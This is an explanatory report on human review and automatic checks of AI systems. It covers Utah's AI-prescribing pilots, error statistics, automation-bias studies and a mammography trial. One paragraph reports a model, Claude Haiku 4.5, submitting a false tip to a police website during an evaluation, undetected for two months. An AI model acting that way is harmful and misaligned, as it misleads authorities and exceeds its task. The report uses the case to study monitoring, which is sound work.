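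No financial or medical regulator appears to require hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs or statistical checks to verify which model ran. The FDA and ESMA want records of versions and changes, but generally accept the manufacturer's or firm's own account of them. Financial and medical regulators also don't appear to require firms to keep a model's written reasoning, although ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

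## Utah's staged medical review and the limits of human checking

Most operators rely on a person to read the agent's output and judge whether a ranking like E. Novak's is right. Since January 2026, the US state of Utah has been testing how much of this review is needed when AI systems renew or issue prescriptions. Under the pilots' plans, doctors first approve every prescription, then check prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally check only a sample.

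Prescribing closely resembles triage, because the system has to decide which patients to send to a doctor. Doctronic, the first company in the scheme, uses a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms, other drugs and medical history, and offers a video consultation to anyone it finds ineligible for a refill. A reporter tested it for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) with a drug that normally qualifies, but the chatbot refused and sent the reporter to a doctor. A wrong refusal takes some of the patient's time, but a wrong renewal may mean that a patient whose condition is getting worse doesn't see a doctor.

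### How the pilots work

Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax a state rule for one company to find out whether the rule should change. The relaxation lasts up to 12 months and can be extended at most twice. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the agency regulating the field must also sign the agreement. For Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws as long as the company kept to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

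| Company | What its AI does | Doctors approve beforehand | Doctors review afterwards | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs for chronic conditions | First 250 cases | Next 1,000 | Samples |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Samples, and audits after incidents |
| Nolla Health | Issues first prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | Samples |

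The Doctronic figures come from Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, and the Legion figures from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and goes further than the other two because no doctor has previously prescribed the drug to the patient. An adult with mild to moderate acne fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The system scores the acne and chooses from a list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It refers severe cases to a doctor. Because it can only choose treatments from the list, it may be closer to a conventional program than to an AI agent, but the pilot's stages of review would suit an agent too.

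In the first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the second, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case later. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Accounts of the last stage differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly review of a sample, while ABC News reports a monthly review of a 10% sample, plus a review of every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

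Every prescription in the pilots goes out under a supervising physician's licence, but once the AI issues prescriptions directly, that physician may not have seen the case. Drug Topics (2026) reports that Doctronic must also tell the pharmacist when a renewal came from an automated system. The pharmacist's record can therefore show both the software and the responsible person, whereas the single decision code in a European order record cannot show both.

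Nolla's contract is also stricter than Robinhood's terms for outside agents. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that its system's outputs cause.

### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's first five months provide the best evidence so far. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

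The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician saw the cases that the first had not approved, but apparently not those that the first had approved too readily. If Nolla's 95% threshold applied to Doctronic, the company would pass on the higher of the two figures and fail on the lower one. Both figures fall short of Legion's threshold of more than 98%.

The system declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of the clinical referrals were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would save some patients an unnecessary consultation, but it could let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped. The Office of AI Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients,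 but a company that pays for its own doctors' time still has some reason to refer fewer.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and based their decisions on the information its chatbot had collected. If the chatbot did not ask about dizziness, the reviewer might not know about it either, and the two could agree on a bad renewal. A patient's full medical record could show what the chatbot had missed. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to that record a condition of the pilot, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better use of records among the pilot's improvements. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

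After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the cases where its system and physicians disagreed as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers found ways a determined user might exploit the system, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

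Nolla's published figures predate its pilot. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, and its medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

Doctronic had also published a study before its launch. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the system's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99% of urgent-care cases, but its diagnosis was the same in only four out of five. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription, so the study provides little evidence about how often a renewal would be wrong.

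### The objections to the pilots

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. This answered the concern about patients in that phase, but not in later ones. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the office.

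Some critics accept AI prescribing in principle but want more evidence first. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to a non-human (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). He and others want AI systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train for years before they can prescribe.

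Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. If Nolla's system is a medical device, it may have needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The Office of AI Policy says its agreements do not affect the FDA's powers, which is true but does not settle whether Nolla needed permission.

The companies send the state monthly reports on overall performance, and the state audits the main figures. The reports are not meant to contain identifiable patient records. An official could see from them that agreement had fallen from 97% to 93%, for example, but would need the companies' own traces to find out why.

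### What 100 or 500 cases can show

If Nolla's physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the system makes errors independently at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so finding no errors in 500 cases would lower the limit to about 0.6%.

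| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

An error rate of 1% would therefore go unseen in the first stage more than a third of the time. Whether that matters depends on the error. A slightly weak acne cream in one case out of 100 does little harm. A dangerous drug interaction in one case out of 1,000 would be serious in a national service, but 500 reviewed cases would probably not include one.

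These figures also assume that the physicians recognise every error they see. If they miss 40% of errors, finding none in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 5%, and the chance that a 1% error rate goes undetected rises from 37% to 55%. A second physician's review of each case helps only if one physician tends to catch what the other misses.

The 95% agreement threshold allows five disagreements in 100 cases. A system that physicians agree with 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of passing. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports, would have about a one in five chance of failing. Disagreements are not always errors, since two competent doctors may choose different creams for the same patient.

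The reviewed cases also have to resemble later ones. Doctronic's original agreement let the whole pilot advance after 250 prescriptions, which averages fewer than two for each of about 190 drugs. If many of those were routine blood pressure renewals, the pilot could have advanced with some drugs never checked by a physician. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group advances. If reviewers found no errors in those 250, the plausible error rate for the group would be at most about 1.2%, though a rare drug within it could still escape review.

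Changing the model raises the same difficulty. If Nolla replaced its model after the 400th patient, those 400 cases would be weaker evidence about the new version, and the company would have to decide whether to restart the count.

In the last stage, a random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any particular dangerous prescription. Reviewing every reported side effect catches some of the missed prescriptions, but only after they have harmed a patient.

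#### Errors that people find months later

The usefulness of a review after the event also depends on how soon it happens. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in Nolla's second stage, while the company itself promises them at least weekly. A delay of a few days rarely matters much with acne cream, but after a triage decision the patient might already be in hospital by the time anyone reviews it.

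Anthropic described a much longer delay in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A complete trace of the run would have helped investigators in October, but it could have alerted someone in July only if a person or a program had been watching it. A rule blocking the model from submitting forms on outside websites would have stopped the tip even with no one watching.

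### When clinicians accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

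Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7).

That average includes three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. The physicians could have ignored the advice and used their usual references, and they had been warned about such mistakes during training.

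The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. It was also small and used written cases. In Utah, errors should be much rarer than one in two. That means less harm overall, but a reviewer who has approved 200 sound renewals in a row may check the next one less carefully.

Showing reviewers the reasons for an answer may not help much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When an explanation highlighted what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could be due to chance.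 This suggests that a compliance officer or nurse may not catch an agent's mistake by reading its reasoning, although the study used a conventional image model, not a language model.

A clinic could instead have the physician decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The physician's decision would then be more independent of the AI's, and any disagreement would be informative. This takes more time than approving a draft, and clinics usually buy these systems to save time. Nolla's two physicians review each prescription independently of each other, but if both start from the AI's recommendation, it can mislead them both.

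Comparable evidence from finance is scarcer, and in one well-known experiment auditors gave AI too little weight, whereas the physicians in Pakistan had given it too much. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate. Auditors who got this evidence from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who got it from a human specialist.

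Both results may reflect a preference for the answer that requires less work or conflict. A physician who accepts the AI's advice avoids having to make a new diagnosis, while an auditor who discounts it avoids an argument with a client. If so, an officer reviewing suspicious payments might be too quick to accept an agent's decision to close an alert and too quick to doubt its decision to escalate one. Neither experiment tested this, but a bank could by planting wrongly closed and wrongly escalated alerts among its agent's cases.

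### The Swedish mammography trial

Radiologists are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

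A large trial in Sweden nevertheless found that AI improved screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan without AI, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, specialised image software, not a language model, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the software had marked.

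| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Screening with AI missed 19.5% of cancers, compared with 26.2% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. There were also 12% fewer cancers found between screenings, but this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

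The two findings are compatible. A wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist badly, but if the software is right often enough, the cancers it helps to find outnumber the ones it causes the radiologist to miss. This has to be measured for each system and task, because a less accurate system could cause radiologists to miss more cancers than it helps them find.

For most scans, then, software can check a radiologist's reading better than a second radiologist can. But a radiologist still read every scan in the trial, and two read the riskiest ones. The trial therefore supports replacing a second human check, but not the only one. In their later stages, Utah's pilots remove the only human check before a prescription goes out.

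The trial also had a better measure of success, cancers that appeared between screenings, which showed what the readers had missed. Utah mainly measures whether physicians agree with the AI. By that standard, a cancer that AI helped find in Sweden would have counted against it if two radiologists would have missed it. A prescribing pilot could similarly track what happens to patients, such as how many end up in hospital or return with the same complaint. Nolla could do this fairly easily because its acne patients check in weekly.

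### Combining people with automatic checks

An operator can estimate how many errors will remain after both human review and automatic verification:

errors left = cases × error rate × share missed by reviewers × share missed by checks

Suppose an agent gets 1% of 10,000 cases wrong, and reviewers and automatic checks each miss 40% of the errors. If the misses are independent, 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 errors get past both. If the checks miss exactly the same errors as the reviewers, 40 get through, as many as with reviewers alone.

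| Method | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 10,000 × 1% | 100 |
| Reviewers alone | 100 × 40% | 40 |
| Reviewers and checks, independent misses | 100 × 40% × 40% | 16 |
| Reviewers and checks, identical misses | 100 × 40% × 100% | 40 |
| Independent misses, but reviewers relax and miss 70% | 100 × 70% × 40% | 28 |

The last factor should therefore be the share of reviewers' missed errors that the checks also miss. It would be zero if the checks caught all 40. Two methods with modest success rates can work well together if they fail on different errors, but a second physician who reads the same summary as the first may add little.

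The bottom row allows for automation bias. Reviewers who know that software has already checked a case may read it less carefully, which would cancel part of the benefit. The operator can measure this by planting errors and comparing how many the reviewers catch with and without the software's checks.

Checks can also overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. If they catch 60 of the 100 errors but also flag 2% of the 9,900 correct cases, 198 of the 258 warnings are false. Reviewers may start to dismiss every warning, much as Knight's staff ignored the router's emails. It would be better to let rules with few false alarms block cases automatically and send only the doubtful cases to a person.

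Which method suits an error depends mainly on whether someone can state the right answer, or a rule for finding it, in advance.

| Error | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens another patient's or client's record | Automatic check | A program can compare identifiers every time, while the wrong record may look plausible to a reader |
| The prescription is for a drug outside the permitted list | Automatic check | The list is fixed, and the program can block the prescription |
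| A total, date or dose is miscalculated | Automatic check | A program can repeat the calculation |
| A cited source does not exist | Automatic check, then a person | Citation checks find most real sources, but a person has to look for the rest |
| A rash in a photograph is not acne | Human review | A doctor may recognise something that the system has no category for |
| The facts are right but the conclusion is unreasonable | Human review | No rule covers every innocent explanation for a payment or every mix of symptoms |
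| The agent repeats a bad order hundreds of times a minute | Automatic block | A person cannot respond in time |
| The agent never asked about an important symptom | Both | A program can require standard questions, and a doctor can ask unexpected ones |

Both methods miss some errors because the record lacks the necessary fact, as with the missing letter about client 4471's new mandate. A patient may also forget to mention a drug that another doctor prescribed. To catch such errors, the operator has to check with the client or patient, for example by asking them to confirm the main facts before the agent acts.
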